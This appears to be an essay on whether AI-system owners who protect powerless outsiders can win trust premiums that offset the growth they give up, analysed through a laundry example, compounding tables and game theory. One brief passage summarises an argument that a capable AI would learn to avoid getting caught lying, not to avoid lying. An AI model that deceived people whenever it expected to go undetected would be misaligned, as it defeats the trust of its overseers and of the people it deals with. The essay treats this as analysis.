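# Can a growth maximizer earn the same trust as an owner who cares about the powerless?

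## What trust premiums are and what they are supposed to offset

Companies, governments and individuals own AI systems that write software, answer customers and carry out parts of scientific research. If such systems come to do most of the work that people now do for wages, their owners will collect most of the income, and much will depend on how they use it. Research on AI safety has mostly dealt with the earlier problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its owner or designer intends. Suppose engineers solve that problem and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Owners will still want different things, and pursuing some of them will slow an owner's growth.

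Two commercial laundries operate on the same river. The owner of the first spends every spare dollar on machines to earn money for more machines, and has no other plan for it. She is a *growth maximizer*, meaning an owner (human or AI) that values resources only as a means to more resources. Hardly anyone is purely like this, since people mostly want money for something else, but the pure type is useful as an extreme case.

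The owner of the second laundry also wants to grow, but he pays to filter his wash water before it reaches a village downstream. Nobody in the village uses the laundry, and no law requires the filter. If his washing machines were AI systems, he would be a *human-centered owner*, one who accepts slower growth for the sake of human welfare, including the welfare of people who can give nothing back. The growth he gives up to pay for the filter is his *values tax*. The tax comes from what he cares about, and better machines would not remove it, since his already work as well as his rival's.

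### Copying what wins

There is a respectable argument that the values tax should be close to zero. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with alien goals controls the remaining 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans should expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. She divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and the humans together keep their 99%.

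That "if" is the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount. "Stealing" here means copying. Suppose the AI wants to fill the world with paperclips, the stock example of a goal that no human shares, and raises money by shrewd investment. An AI working for humans can make the same investments and give the humans the proceeds. Christiano requires that the influence be flexible, so that its holders can decide later how to use it, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. On this picture, the two sides behave identically until the contest for influence is over, and their values make a difference only after that.

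By this reasoning, the second laundry should leave out the filter, match its rival machine for machine, and clean the river later with a much larger fortune, but the villagers drink the water in the meantime. An owner who cares about people alive now cannot put off all of that care until the business has finished growing, and to that extent he cannot copy a rival who does not care about them.

Christiano listed this difficulty among eleven ways the assumption could fail. If the AI with 1% of resources spends everything on shaping the future while humans spend a tenth of what they have, he would not be surprised if it ended up with about 10% of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time advantage that does not change the basic dynamics, and thought a majority might recover the lost influence, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai, arguing with him in the comments, found this too glib,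 since even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation to reason with, though he did not claim it was strictly true. He also thought the ways it can fail were worth studying one at a time.

Joe Carlsmith is more worried in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), where he separates two burdens that people often conflate. An alignment tax, in the usual sense, is the extra burden of giving an AI system good goals when other goals are easier to give it. A values tax comes from "the content of the values", and would remain even if giving the system good goals added no burden. Carlsmith describes several forms of it. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may face rivals that will do all three. The most competitive way of organising work might involve exploitation, which a good agent counts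 as a loss in itself and its rival does not. A good agent may have frail human bodies to protect. It may also stop to reflect on what it is doing, while a less careful competitor goes ahead.

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, such an agent might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would think that mad, because it wanted the galaxy for paperclips. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so a credible agreement helps both, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier. No such deal is possible with the locusts, because they want the consumption that others see as waste. During the questions afterwards, he regretted the word "locust" because it makes a rival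 sound like a pest, and he suggested "power maximizer" instead. The growth maximizer with her laundry resembles this agent on a small, commercial scale.

I suspect most readers will give the galaxies example little weight. Carlsmith concedes that he can pick whichever rival does best against good values, though that rival may never appear in a real contest. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, in which case a slow grower could at least keep what it had.

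The milder claim does not depend on space travel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes tradeoffs between growth and safety, or growth and ethics, in which the most reckless companies or countries grow faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who do not make power a priority tend to lose influence to those who do, and that this could end in catastrophe even with aligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the more conscientious actors may lower their standards to keep up. The second laundry can always escape its values tax and keep pace with the first by switching off the filter, but the village then loses the only owner who cared about it.

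A related worry concerns people who own no AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve ordinary people largely because they need them. Firms need workers, and wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where AI systems supply the labour and the tax base. Strikes and boycotts would lose force for the same reason. The economy could drift away from what most people want even if every AI system did its assigned job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. But if the thesis is even partly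 right, the welfare of many people will depend on owners who look after them without needing to, and those owners bear the values tax.

### Who pays for trust

One hope is that other people will make up the difference. A *trust premium* is the better price, cheaper credit, lighter monitoring or political tolerance that a trusted party receives. A hotel stops counting its linen when the laundry has never lost a sheet. A bank asks for less collateral and a lower interest rate from a borrower who has always repaid on time. Counting sheets and valuing collateral cost money, so the two sides can share what they save. An owner of AI systems might benefit in the same way if customers let its systems handle their accounts without checking every entry.

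The hotel and the bank are *counterparties*, who deal with the laundry by choice and can change the terms or leave. The villagers downstream are *outsiders*, whom the laundry's conduct affects even though they have no dealings with it. Economists call the dirty water an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on someone outside it. Outsiders have no price to lower and no loan to offer, so the villagers cannot pay either laundry a commercial premium, whatever they think of it.

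They might still have *leverage*, the ability to make another party worse off by withdrawing, punishing or voting. The hotel has leverage because it can send its sheets elsewhere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes a similar idea from biology, where partners keep each other from cheating by withholding something the other needs. In the paper's model, humans have leverage over AI when it depends on what they supply, or when they can impose losses that are large relative to what it can produce. The model is about AI systems with goals of their own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it.

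Being a counterparty and having leverage often go together, but a person can have either without the other. A woman who irons shirts at the only laundry within reach of her home is a counterparty on paper, because she signed a contract and may resign whenever she likes. If she resigns, she loses her income and the laundry loses a few days finding someone else, so her distrust will hardly change its terms. If the villagers vote in the district that licenses the laundry, they have leverage over it even if they have never been its customers.

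A worker's contract with a laundry does not show that the laundry has made her better off. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. If the laundry drove the town's other employers out of business, she might gladly accept its offer, receive all her wages, and still be poorer than she was the year before it opened.

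At the end of Carlsmith's talk, an audience member suggested that competition might reward goodness, since firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond more to the demands of people with more power and resources. He had also doubted that the advantages of cooperation would let love and friendship survive hard competition, saying "People aren't nice to the weak". In his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Beren Millidge discussed the closely related question of how human values might survive among many competing AI systems.

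### One percentage point a year

Even a small values tax becomes serious over time. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth. The growth maximizer's wealth grows 10% a year, while the human-centered owner's grows 9% because of a one-point values tax. After 100 years, the growth maximizer's wealth has multiplied by 1.10¹⁰⁰, or about 13,781, and the human-centered owner's by 1.09¹⁰⁰, or about 5,529. The human-centered owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 29%.

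Now suppose that people trust him more and offer him better terms, which raise his growth but not hers. His share of their joint wealth would change as follows.

| Years | No premium | Half a point a year | One point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| 200 | 14% | 29% | 50% |

A premium of one point every year keeps the caring owner level with the growth maximizer, while half a point only doubles the time he takes to fall behind. The premium has to recur every year because the tax does. If all of it came through cheaper credit, an owner whose debts equal his own wealth would have to borrow at one point below his rival's rate, and an owner with a quarter of that debt would need a discount of four points.

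The example assumes that the tax permanently slows growth, which Christiano doubted. If the human-centered owner had instead given away a tenth of his wealth at the start and then grown at 10% like his rival, he would hold about 47% of the total after one year and still hold that share after a thousand. A filter that he buys once is more like that gift, while running costs that rise with every load of washing are more like a lower growth rate. Real owners presumably face some of each, and growth rates are unlikely to stay fixed for a century, so the figures only illustrate compounding.

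His share still matters for things in limited supply, such as land, energy and political influence, because a richer bidder can push the price beyond his reach. For many other purposes it does not matter, since he is more than five thousand times richer than he was. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish people who stay well off but lose their say in how the economy runs from people who can no longer afford necessities because AI systems have outbid them. An owner who means to protect the villagers in either situation needs a large enough share to do it.

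The calculation depends on only the human-centered owner receiving the premium. If both owners receive the extra point, the gap between them stays almost as wide as before. The human-centered owner therefore needs an *exclusive premium*, the part of a trust premium that human-centered owners receive and growth maximizers cannot obtain. It is not obvious that such a premium exists, because the first laundry also returns every sheet and repays every loan on time, since doing so is profitable. The hotel and the bank may therefore trust its owner as much as they trust her rival, even while her waste water keeps running down to the village.

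## The view that competition rewards those who really care

Some people doubt that caring about others is a handicap. They point out that kindness and honesty exist in a species that evolved under harsh competition, so these traits presumably helped our ancestors survive. On this view, the second laundry owner's conscience is an asset, and his rival will sooner or later suffer for lacking one.

Millidge built his December 2025 talk around this idea, in answer to a fear he took from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The fear is that AI systems, which can copy themselves very quickly, might multiply until there are barely enough resources to go round. Under that pressure even a small values tax would be ruinous, and eventually only identical growth maximizers would remain.

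Millidge looked for places where living things already compete that hard. Plankton all live on sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. Energy that an organism spends on one ability is not available for another, so none can be best at everything. When a species becomes common, other species also gain more by evolving to counter it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to people banding together against someone who is taking over. This is a reason to expect variety among competing AI systems but not kindness, and he grants that plankton presumably have no values at all.

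He uses human beings as his example of how competition can produce kindness. A group whose members help each other is stronger than the same people fighting separately, so competition favored feelings that hold groups together. Friendship leads people to help each other out of trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy turns them against any member who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the others. Societies added ideas that they could teach, such as honor, justice and charity, which help large numbers of people cooperate. He thinks liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

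On this view, values are "some kind of distilled heuristic of the game theory underlying cooperation". "Thou shalt not steal", for example, condenses a long calculation about how other people respond to thieves. Competing AI systems would face much the same calculation, so they might arrive at much the same rules even if nobody taught them any.

Alexander's essay also describes companies that pollute and underpay because competition forces them to. Millidge treats this as a kind of defection, meaning a failure to cooperate that benefits the defector, and replies that any lasting group must find ways to punish defectors. I think this reply gives too little attention to cases like the river. The town's businesses have a reason to punish a laundry that steals linen, since any of them could be its next victim. But unless they already care about the village, they have no such reason to punish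 the laundry for dirtying water that only the village drinks.

### What the argument needs

Millidge expects cooperative values to appear only under certain conditions. The first is that many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, whereas a dictator has no need to bargain. But Millidge notes a large gap between being stronger than any other agent and being stronger than all of them combined, and an agent in that gap still has to worry about its neighbors joining forces.

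The parties must also be able to gain from trade, or they have nothing to lose by falling out. Two agents with exactly opposed goals have no deal to make. Humans can usually find one because they want many different things at different times. A system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers would have less to exchange.

Memory and reputation make honesty profitable. In an invented example, two traders each make $10,000 from a deal if both are honest. If only one cheats, the cheat makes $14,000 and the honest trader gets nothing, and if both cheat, each makes $4,000. In a single deal, a trader makes more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose they may deal again, and the victim of a cheat cheats back in every later deal. Cheating then gains $4,000 once and loses $6,000 in each later deal. If the chance of a further deal is always *p*, the expected number of later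 deals is *p*/(1 − *p*), so honesty is more profitable when 6,000 × *p*/(1 − *p*) is more than 4,000, or when *p* is above 40%. Millidge favors a milder rule, forgiving tit-for-tat, under which a trader punishes a cheat but cooperates again once the cheat does.

He adds communication, because large-scale cooperation takes a lot of diplomacy. He also thinks that cheating has to be possible but preventable. Much of human morality exists to prevent cheating, so many of our values would no longer serve a purpose if AI systems could read one another's thoughts and deception disappeared.

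The last condition is limited computation. People follow rules because working out the consequences of every theft would take too much thought. An agent with enough computing power could calculate each time whether to cooperate or cheat. It might never find a good time to cheat, and a society of such agents could still look civilized, but Millidge doubts that moral philosophers would say it had values.

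He is unsure whether AI systems will meet these conditions. Long memories and fast communication should make cooperation easier for them than for humans, while large gaps in power would make it harder. He advises aligning as many AI systems as possible, because a population that does not want to be turned into paperclips has a strong incentive to band together and stop the occasional system that wants to make them.

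The villagers downstream have no power and no trade to withhold, so they don't meet the first two conditions. Whatever values competition produces among the laundry, the hotel and the bank, it gives none of them a reason to protect the village.

### Why it can pay to blush

Even among trading partners, reputation fails to deter cheating when a deal happens only once or when nobody would discover the cheat. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, examined situations where people gain by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do. A blush may give away a lie, for example, but people will trust someone they know blushes when he lies, and their trust can be worth more to him than the lies he has to give up.

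Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that emotions work as commitment devices in this theory. Guilt stops a person from cheating even when a dispassionate calculation favors it. Anger makes him punish someone who has cheated him even when doing so does him more harm than good, which gives cheats a reason to leave him alone. The book opens with a massacre of McCoys by Hatfields, which was irrational and self-defeating at the time, but a violent temper that ruins a man in one feud can still have kept him out of many others. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* presents this distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward as the key to the theory.

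The same holds for gentler feelings. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined a shopper who refuses cheap South African fruit because of apartheid, even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that a boycott won't do any good. Frank argues that people who act on such feelings do much better in life than selfish people who calculate everything.

A conscience is useful in this way only if others can detect it at least some of the time. If nobody could tell honest people from calculating ones, the calculating ones would get the same deals and cheat on them. They would have to deal with one another if everybody could spot them at a glance, as in an example from the teaching site Living Economics, where they are born with a letter D on their foreheads. In real life, people can tell the difference only some of the time, and Frank's theory allows honest and dishonest people to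 coexist under those conditions.

The invented figures from above show how such a mixture could arise. Suppose that strangers pair off for a single deal that nobody will hear about afterwards. Honest people never cheat, because they would feel too bad about it, while calculators always do. Anyone can spend $2,000 to find out which kind a stranger is, perhaps over an expensive dinner. An honest trader who pays for the dinner can choose an honest partner and keeps $8,000. One who doesn't pay has to accept a random partner, and earns on average $10,000 multiplied by the honest share of the population. So the dinner is worth buying only if fewer than 80% of people are honest.

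If whichever type earns more becomes more common, the population ends up hovering around 80% honest. When the honest share is below 80%, honest people check everybody and deal only with each other. They make $8,000 while the calculators cheat one another for $4,000, so honesty spreads. Above 80%, honest people stop checking, so cheating pays better and spreads. When 90% of people are honest, for example, an honest trader makes $9,000 on average and a calculator makes $13,000. The cheaper it is to check, the larger the honest share ends up.

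| Cost of checking a stranger | Share of honest people | What an honest trader earns |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 95% | $9,500 |
| $2,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| $5,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| More than $6,000 | None in the long run | – |

In the last row, honesty dies out because honest traders who pay for the check keep less than the $4,000 that calculators make by cheating each other, and calculators cheat the honest traders who don't pay.

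*When is Trust Robust?* (2024) describes a less predictable economy, in which some members are scoundrels who cheat at every opportunity. The others cheat only when the cost is low enough, and that cost falls as cheating becomes more common. Such an economy can have high or low trust, depending on where it starts. Oddly, the high-trust state becomes more fragile as the scoundrels become fewer, until an arbitrarily small disturbance can upset it. If real economies are like this, a trustworthy owner could lose his trust premium just because other people's behavior changed.

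Frank's theory gives the human-centered owner his best chance of an exclusive premium. In the example, he gets deals that a growth maximizer cannot get, however clever she is, because people can find out that she would cheat them. But once the population has settled at 80% honest, both types must earn about the same on average, since otherwise one of them would still be spreading. The honest trader's better deals then only make up for what he loses by not cheating, so he has no extra money for a filter on the river. He comes out ahead only while honest people make up less than 80% of the population, when they earn twice as much as the calculators.

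A defender of the theory could reply that scruples tend to come together. The shopper gets nothing from the people who picked the fruit she refused, but a neighbor who saw her refuse it might be more willing to lend her money. If people who protect outsiders are also more honest with partners, and if observers can recognize them (psychologists have run experiments on whether they can), then an owner with this filter is easier to check, and he might recover part of the values tax through better terms. But the reply depends on facts about people that the logic of commitment doesn't guarantee, since a man who blushes whenever he lies to a banker can still be indifferent to the outsiders he harms.

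### Trust between companies

Thomas Jones applied this reasoning to companies in *Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* (1995). A company's stakeholders are people with an interest in what it does, such as its workers, suppliers and lenders. Drawing on Frank's work, Jones argued that companies that deal with their stakeholders on the basis of trust and cooperation gain an advantage over those that do not. The theory is "instrumental" because it concerns how good treatment benefits the company, not whether the company owes it to anyone.

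Jones, Harrison and Felps (2018) argued in *How Applying Instrumental Stakeholder Theory Can Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* that close and trusting relations are difficult to imitate, and that this is part of what makes them valuable. That would explain why not every company treats people well, even if doing so is profitable. The first laundry's owner can buy the same machines as her rival, but she can't quickly build the kind of trust he and the hotel developed over ten years. He told the hotel about every broken boiler before it noticed, and the hotel told him about its quiet months before he hired extra staff. Jones, Harrison and Felps also accepted that such relations are expensive to build and worth more in some settings than in others.

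This makes the premium hard for a latecomer to obtain, but the latecomer may be the owner who cares. If the growth maximizer had opened her laundry ten years earlier and been just as candid about her boilers, she would have the hotel's trust and the caring owner would be trying to win it. The theory rules her out for good only if Frank is also right that partners can tell someone who cares about them from someone who has worked out that candor is profitable.

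### Habits and friends

The sharpest objection to Millidge's version came from a commenter on his talk, who thought he had blurred the line between valuing friendship for its own sake and being friendly out of habit. Some people act like friends because it helps them get something else. Of these, some work out each time whether friendliness will help, while others follow a habit they learned earlier. The habit looks as automatic from outside as valuing friendship for its own sake, but the two lead to very different behavior when circumstances change.

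Habits that people learn because they are useful tend to disappear once they stop being useful. The commenter learned as a child to ask his parents to drive him places, and stopped almost as soon as it no longer served him. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will change their gait at once in high heels. A person who cooperates out of habit will likewise betray his allies when betrayal begins to benefit him, though he may take a little longer to think of it than someone who was calculating all along. The commenter called neither of them a real friend and saw no value in their cooperation for its own sake.

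Millidge supposed that agents would keep their rules as long as they lacked the computing power to calculate everything, but they need very little intelligence to notice that a rule no longer benefits them or to add an exception to it. The commenter remarked that even the dumbest person you know follows thousands of such rules and revises them all the time. A growth maximizer might follow the rule "do not cheat customers" for years and drop it once a customer can no longer hurt her. *Terminal concern*, which means caring about someone's welfare for its own sake, does not depend on the customer's ability to hurt her.

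Frank's blusher is safer from this objection. He did not start blushing because it was useful, and he cannot stop when it becomes inconvenient. His feelings may have evolved because they helped his ancestors, but that is not why he keeps a promise today. A second commenter complained that Millidge had the order wrong, since people value friendship first and cooperate as a result. I think both orders can be right, because competition among our ancestors may have produced creatures who care about their friends and now cooperate for that reason.

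Whether something similar happens with AI systems depends on how people build them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that a system which searches for the actions that best achieve its goal will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution made humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI systems of this kind. He exempts today's language models because he believes they get almost all of their abilities by imitating people, but he expects that superintelligent systems will have to search for actions in the more dangerous way. One reader replied that systems which start by imitating humans might keep human-like goals as they become more capable. If Byrnes is right, competition could make a growth maximizer's AI systems very reliable partners without making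 them care about the people they deal with.

Other commenters asked whom the cooperation would include. One commenter could imagine a society of machines with trust, reputation and even something like affection, but saw no reason to be confident that it would have a place for humans. He compared such machines to corporations, which can make agreements and protect their reputations. He was glad that they could, but he did not care about corporations for their own sake and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and found our treatment of other animals discouraging.

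When a third commenter wrote that no natural force reliably produces goodness, Millidge mostly conceded the point. He wrote that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He still thought that competing systems might tend towards cooperation from many different starting points, but he added that this cooperation does not have to involve humans and that the resulting values may not be ones we would call good.

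## The view that a growth maximizer can earn the same trust by calculation

*Instrumental cooperation* means keeping promises and dealing fairly because it is profitable, and the owner of the first laundry can do as much of it as anyone. If it earns her the same terms as her rival gets, his concern for the village gives him no advantage, and he still has to pay for the filter.

This view reverses strategy stealing, because the growth maximizer does the copying. She can study how a trustworthy owner gets cheap credit, behave as he does without sharing his reasons, and keep the savings.

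Christiano noticed one strategy that is harder to copy. People can choose to work with others who share their values, and this helps them more when those values are common. A minority therefore can't copy a majority that does this, though a majority can copy a minority. If most customers and lenders cared about the village and dealt only with owners who cared too, the growth maximizer could not make up the loss by finding people who share her values, so her case depends on their not being this selective.

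### The argument in steps

1. Counterparties set their terms by how an owner treats them, and not by how the owner treats outsiders who have no leverage.
2. As long as counterparties have leverage, a growth maximizer earns more by treating them fairly than by cheating them.
3. Counterparties offer the same terms to an owner who is fair by calculation as to one who is fair out of concern.
4. An owner can be fair to counterparties while harming outsiders.
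5. Protecting outsiders slows an owner's growth.
6. Therefore a growth maximizer receives the same trust premium as a human-centered owner, who has no exclusive premium to set against his values tax.

Premise 1 is false if firms lose business when they harm people outside the deal, and economists have tried to measure whether they do. It is also false if enough buyers pay higher prices, or enough workers accept lower wages, to protect those people.

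Frank's theory contradicts premise 3, because his honest traders get deals that calculators can't. The idea that kindness to the powerless reveals something about a partner also contradicts it. If the hotel manager believes that a man who filters his waste water is less likely to lose her sheets, she may offer him better terms because of the filter, even if she never thinks about the village.

Premise 2 covers only counterparties with leverage. A supplier who expects to lose his leverage may ask for protection while he can still get it, and he may ask more of a growth maximizer than of an owner he expects to treat him decently afterwards. Premise 4 depends largely on psychology, since an owner or AI system that makes a habit of harming outsiders might come to treat partners the same way. Premise 5 fails whenever protection pays for itself, as it would if the filter recovered enough soap to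 cover its cost, but then there is no values tax to offset.

### Protection money

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a firm will keep promises that no court can enforce. They assumed that the firm's managers want only wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". Buyers in their model can't fully judge quality, such as how a hamburger tastes, before they pay. But buyers talk to one another, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them as customers.

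Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing every customer isn't enough to keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market the price only just covers the cost of production, so the firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up. It would do better to sell bad goods once at the price of good ones and then close. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check in advance. To get anything better, they have to pay more than it costs to make, which gives the firm a continuing profit to lose. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money".

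Suppose the hotel's business earns the first laundry $10,000 a year if its owner washes the sheets properly. She could instead skip the soap, charge the full price and make $50,000 before the guests complain and the hotel leaves for good. Let *d* be what a dollar next year is worth to her today. Honest trade is then worth $10,000 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …), or $10,000/(1 − *d*). This is at least $50,000, and so she stays honest, if *d* is at least 0.8, which means an interest rate of 25% or less.

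The chance that the hotel stays open also affects *d*. With interest at 5% and a one-in-ten chance each year that the hotel closes, the prospect of a dollar next year is worth about 86 cents today, and she washes the sheets. If the chance of closure is one in five, it is worth about 76 cents and she cheats. Thin profits also make her more likely to cheat. If competition cut her honest profit to 1 a year, *d* would have to be at least 0.98 for her to stay honest, and with no profit at all she would always cheat.

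A growth-maximizing owner doesn't have to like anybody to make this calculation, and she can make herself easier to trust without changing her character. She can buy things that would become worthless to her if her customers left, such as an expensive sign with her name on it, a carpet cut to fit her shop, or a boiler she can't resell. These purchases work like collateral. Klein and Leffler explain that some franchisers lease their franchisees the land they build on, so that a franchisee who cheats loses the use of whatever he has put there.

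They even count sponsoring charities among these investments, since it shows the public that a firm has spent money it can recover only through years of profitable sales. A growth maximizer could pay for a hospital wing just to convince hotels that she intends to stay in business. The patients would benefit, but the hotels would learn little about whether she cares about patients.

Her pursuit of growth may also help. A firm with growing sales has more to lose by cheating, so Klein and Leffler expect it to need a smaller premium. If the first laundry's profit from the hotel grew by 5% a year, its owner would stay honest even if next year's money were worth only 76% as much as this year's.

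### Eight thousand dollars of dirty water

Suppose a filter costs a laundry 3 a year, and unfiltered water does 8 a year of harm to the villagers. The hotel pays the same either way, because the sheets come back equally white. A laundry keeps 7 a year with the filter and 10 without it.

The growth maximizer's condition for honesty has not changed. She still compares 10/(1 − *d*) with 50. The comparison leaves out the harm of 8 to the villagers, so her decision would be the same if the harm were 80 or 800. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers leave a firm when it gives them less than it promised. The laundry has given the hotel everything it promised, so the hotel would not leave.

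Spending 3 to prevent 8 of harm would benefit the valley as a whole. If the villagers had the money, they could offer her 4 a year to install the filter, and everyone would gain. She would accept, but also notice that they might offer more if she made the water dirtier.

The second laundry's owner has a weaker selfish reason to be honest with the hotel. Suppose he would keep the filter running even in a year when he cheated. Cheating would earn him 47 and honest trade earns him 7 a year, so honesty is more profitable only if 7/(1 − *d*) is at least 47, where *d* is the value of next year's money as a fraction of this year's. That requires *d* to be at least about 0.85. If *d* is 0.82, honesty is more profitable for the growth maximizer, but cheating is more profitable for the second owner. He presumably wouldn't cheat, but a hotel manager who judged laundries only by what they stood to lose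 would trust him less because of the filter.

### When a premium offsets the tax

If both owners in the earlier growth example receive a trust premium of one point, her wealth grows 11% a year and his 10%. After 100 years he holds about 29% of the total, about the same share as if neither had received a premium.

The general rule takes a little algebra. Let *g* be the growth rate that both owners would have without taxes or premiums, and *t* the values tax. He receives a premium *h*, while she receives a premium *m* and spends *c* on imitation, meaning whatever she has to pay for trust that he does not. He then grows at *g* − *t* + *h* and she grows at *g* + *m* − *c*. He keeps up with her only if

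*h* − *m* + *c* ≥ *t*.

Any part of the premium that they both receive cancels out. That leaves his exclusive premium, *h* − *m*, and her cost of imitation, *c*, which together must be at least as large as the values tax. Ordinary honest dealing doesn't count towards *c*, because returning a lost sheet costs them both the same. But she might have to pay auditors to prove things that people believe about him without proof.

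Suppose the owner who cares about the powerless gets a trust premium of one point, and the growth maximizer can get 0.8 of a point by spending 0.3. Her net gain is half a point, so trust gives him an advantage of only half a point over her, which offsets half of his one-point tax. After 100 years he holds about 39% of the total. If imitation cost her more than 0.8, she would stop trying, only he would earn the premium, and he would keep pace with her.

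Imitating him could also cost her just as much as caring about the villagers costs him. If hotels began to demand proof of a working filter, she would have to install one to keep her premium. The two laundries would then grow at the same rate and the villagers would have clean water, although only he would care whether they did. She would still prefer a cheaper imitation, such as running the filter only on inspection days.

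Klein and Leffler's argument implies that neither owner should expect much from the premium in the long run. A price above cost attracts new firms. Since customers would take a lower price as a sign of bad quality, the firms compete through advertising and other collateral instead, until the premium yields only a normal return on what they have spent. In such a market, an extra point of growth for honest dealing would not last unless something prevented rivals from putting up the same collateral. For the human-centered owner to keep that extra growth, his concern for the village would have to be something his rivals can't buy.

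### Whom the bargain leaves out

The idea that fairness is owed only to those with power is much older than the theory of the firm. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that people have rules of justice because they are useful to those who live together. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. They could keep nothing we wanted, and only our kindness would restrain us.

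Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and identifies rough equality of power as Hume's condition for justice. *Hume on Resentment* gives a similar reading, in which people owe justice only to fellow members of a society of rough equals.

Hume thought that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that the Europeans' superiority over the Indians tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the Indians, and made them throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So the powerful can misjudge how far above others they are, and can also lose the kindness that was supposed to remain, which fits Carlsmith's remark that people aren't nice to the weak.

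The villagers are people in a weak position rather than a weaker species, and Hume offers them some hope. He thought that when separate societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage, the boundaries of justice widen to include both. The villagers might come inside those boundaries if the laundry needed them as workers. Until then, their position depends on who owns the laundry. Hume's powerful humans could at least feel compassion, but a growth maximizer by definition has none, so nothing restrains her outside those boundaries.

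A banker might even prefer her for that reason. Hume held that in a famine the authorities may open private granaries without the owners' consent. A human-centered owner who took a similar view of other people's property might spend his next loan repayment on drinking water for a village with cholera, whereas a growth maximizer who wanted another loan would pay on time. If bankers worry about missed repayments of this kind, *h* could be smaller than *m*, which would make the exclusive premium negative.

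Klein and Leffler's seller keeps a promise only if future sales are worth more than cheating. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show something stronger, that self-interested people can rationally accept moral limits on what they do. He recommends what he calls constrained maximization because in many situations everyone does worse if each person directly pursues their own interest. A constrained maximizer keeps a mutually beneficial agreement even in a single deal where she could gain by cheating. Stephen Darwall explains that people can often make such agreements only if they are disposed to keep them.

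If the two traders in the earlier example could see each other's intentions, ordinary maximizers would end up with $4,000 each and constrained maximizers with $10,000.

Gauthier's theory resembles Frank's, but Frank's trader keeps his word because he would feel guilty if he broke it, while Gauthier's has worked out that she benefits from being someone who keeps her word. A growth maximizer could reach the same conclusion. If she owned AI systems, she might build them to keep agreements and let customers inspect how they work, and Frank's honest trader would then lose his advantage. Millidge's critic, who thought that useful habits disappear once they stop being useful, would expect her to rebuild the systems as soon as that became profitable. I think the critic is right unless the maximizer can make the systems hard to change, which she has a selfish reason to do.

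Gauthier's bargain also leaves some people out, because it must be to everyone's advantage. A person who can add nothing to it gives the others no self-interested reason to let them in. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, says it is a misunderstanding to think the bargain excludes animals and small children because they can't agree to anything, since the agreement is purely hypothetical and requires no actual consent.

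Gauthier does include one rule that might help the villagers, a proviso based on John Locke's, which Lehning's *Right Constraints?* (1990) examines in detail. The proviso forbids people to make others worse off, except when necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. It does not require them to make anyone better off, so neither laundry would owe the village a new well.

Dirty water, however, does make the villagers worse off. The growth maximizer could still use the proviso's exception to justify polluting. If there were no village, she would run her laundry without a filter and earn 10. Installing a filter for the villagers' sake would cut her earnings to 7, so she could claim that she pollutes only to avoid becoming worse off. She could also ask why she should accept the proviso at all. Trading partners might refuse to keep agreements with someone who had robbed them beforehand,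 but the villagers have no agreement with her to break.

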